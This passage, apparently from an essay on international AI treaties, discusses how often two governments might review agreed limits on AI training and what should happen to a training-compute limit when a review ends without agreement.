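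Frequent reviews can also help a deal survive new discoveries. In the dispute between A and B, a fixed share couldn't hold when new information might put A's chance of winning at either 0.3 or 0.7. If the news before the next review could move it only to 0.46 or 0.54, an even split would hold in either case. The parties could therefore try to schedule reviews often enough that the evidence rarely changes much from one to the next, and let either side call an extra one after a surprise. This wouldn't help a government that expected every review to go against it, since it could foresee the eventual outcome.

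Very frequent reviews may make tests worse. In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushing efforts to bring out a model's abilities. The parties might need to review simple matters, such as the limit on training compute, more often than results that take months to produce.

The two governments also have to decide what happens if a review ends without agreement. If the limits expire, the side that wants to race can get its way by refusing every proposal. If the limits stay the same, efficiency gains will gradually weaken them, so the same side can also benefit by stalling. A treaty could instead lower the training limit automatically each year unless both governments agreed to keep it. The side that wanted looser limits would then have to negotiate, but it would also have more reason to leave the treaty.
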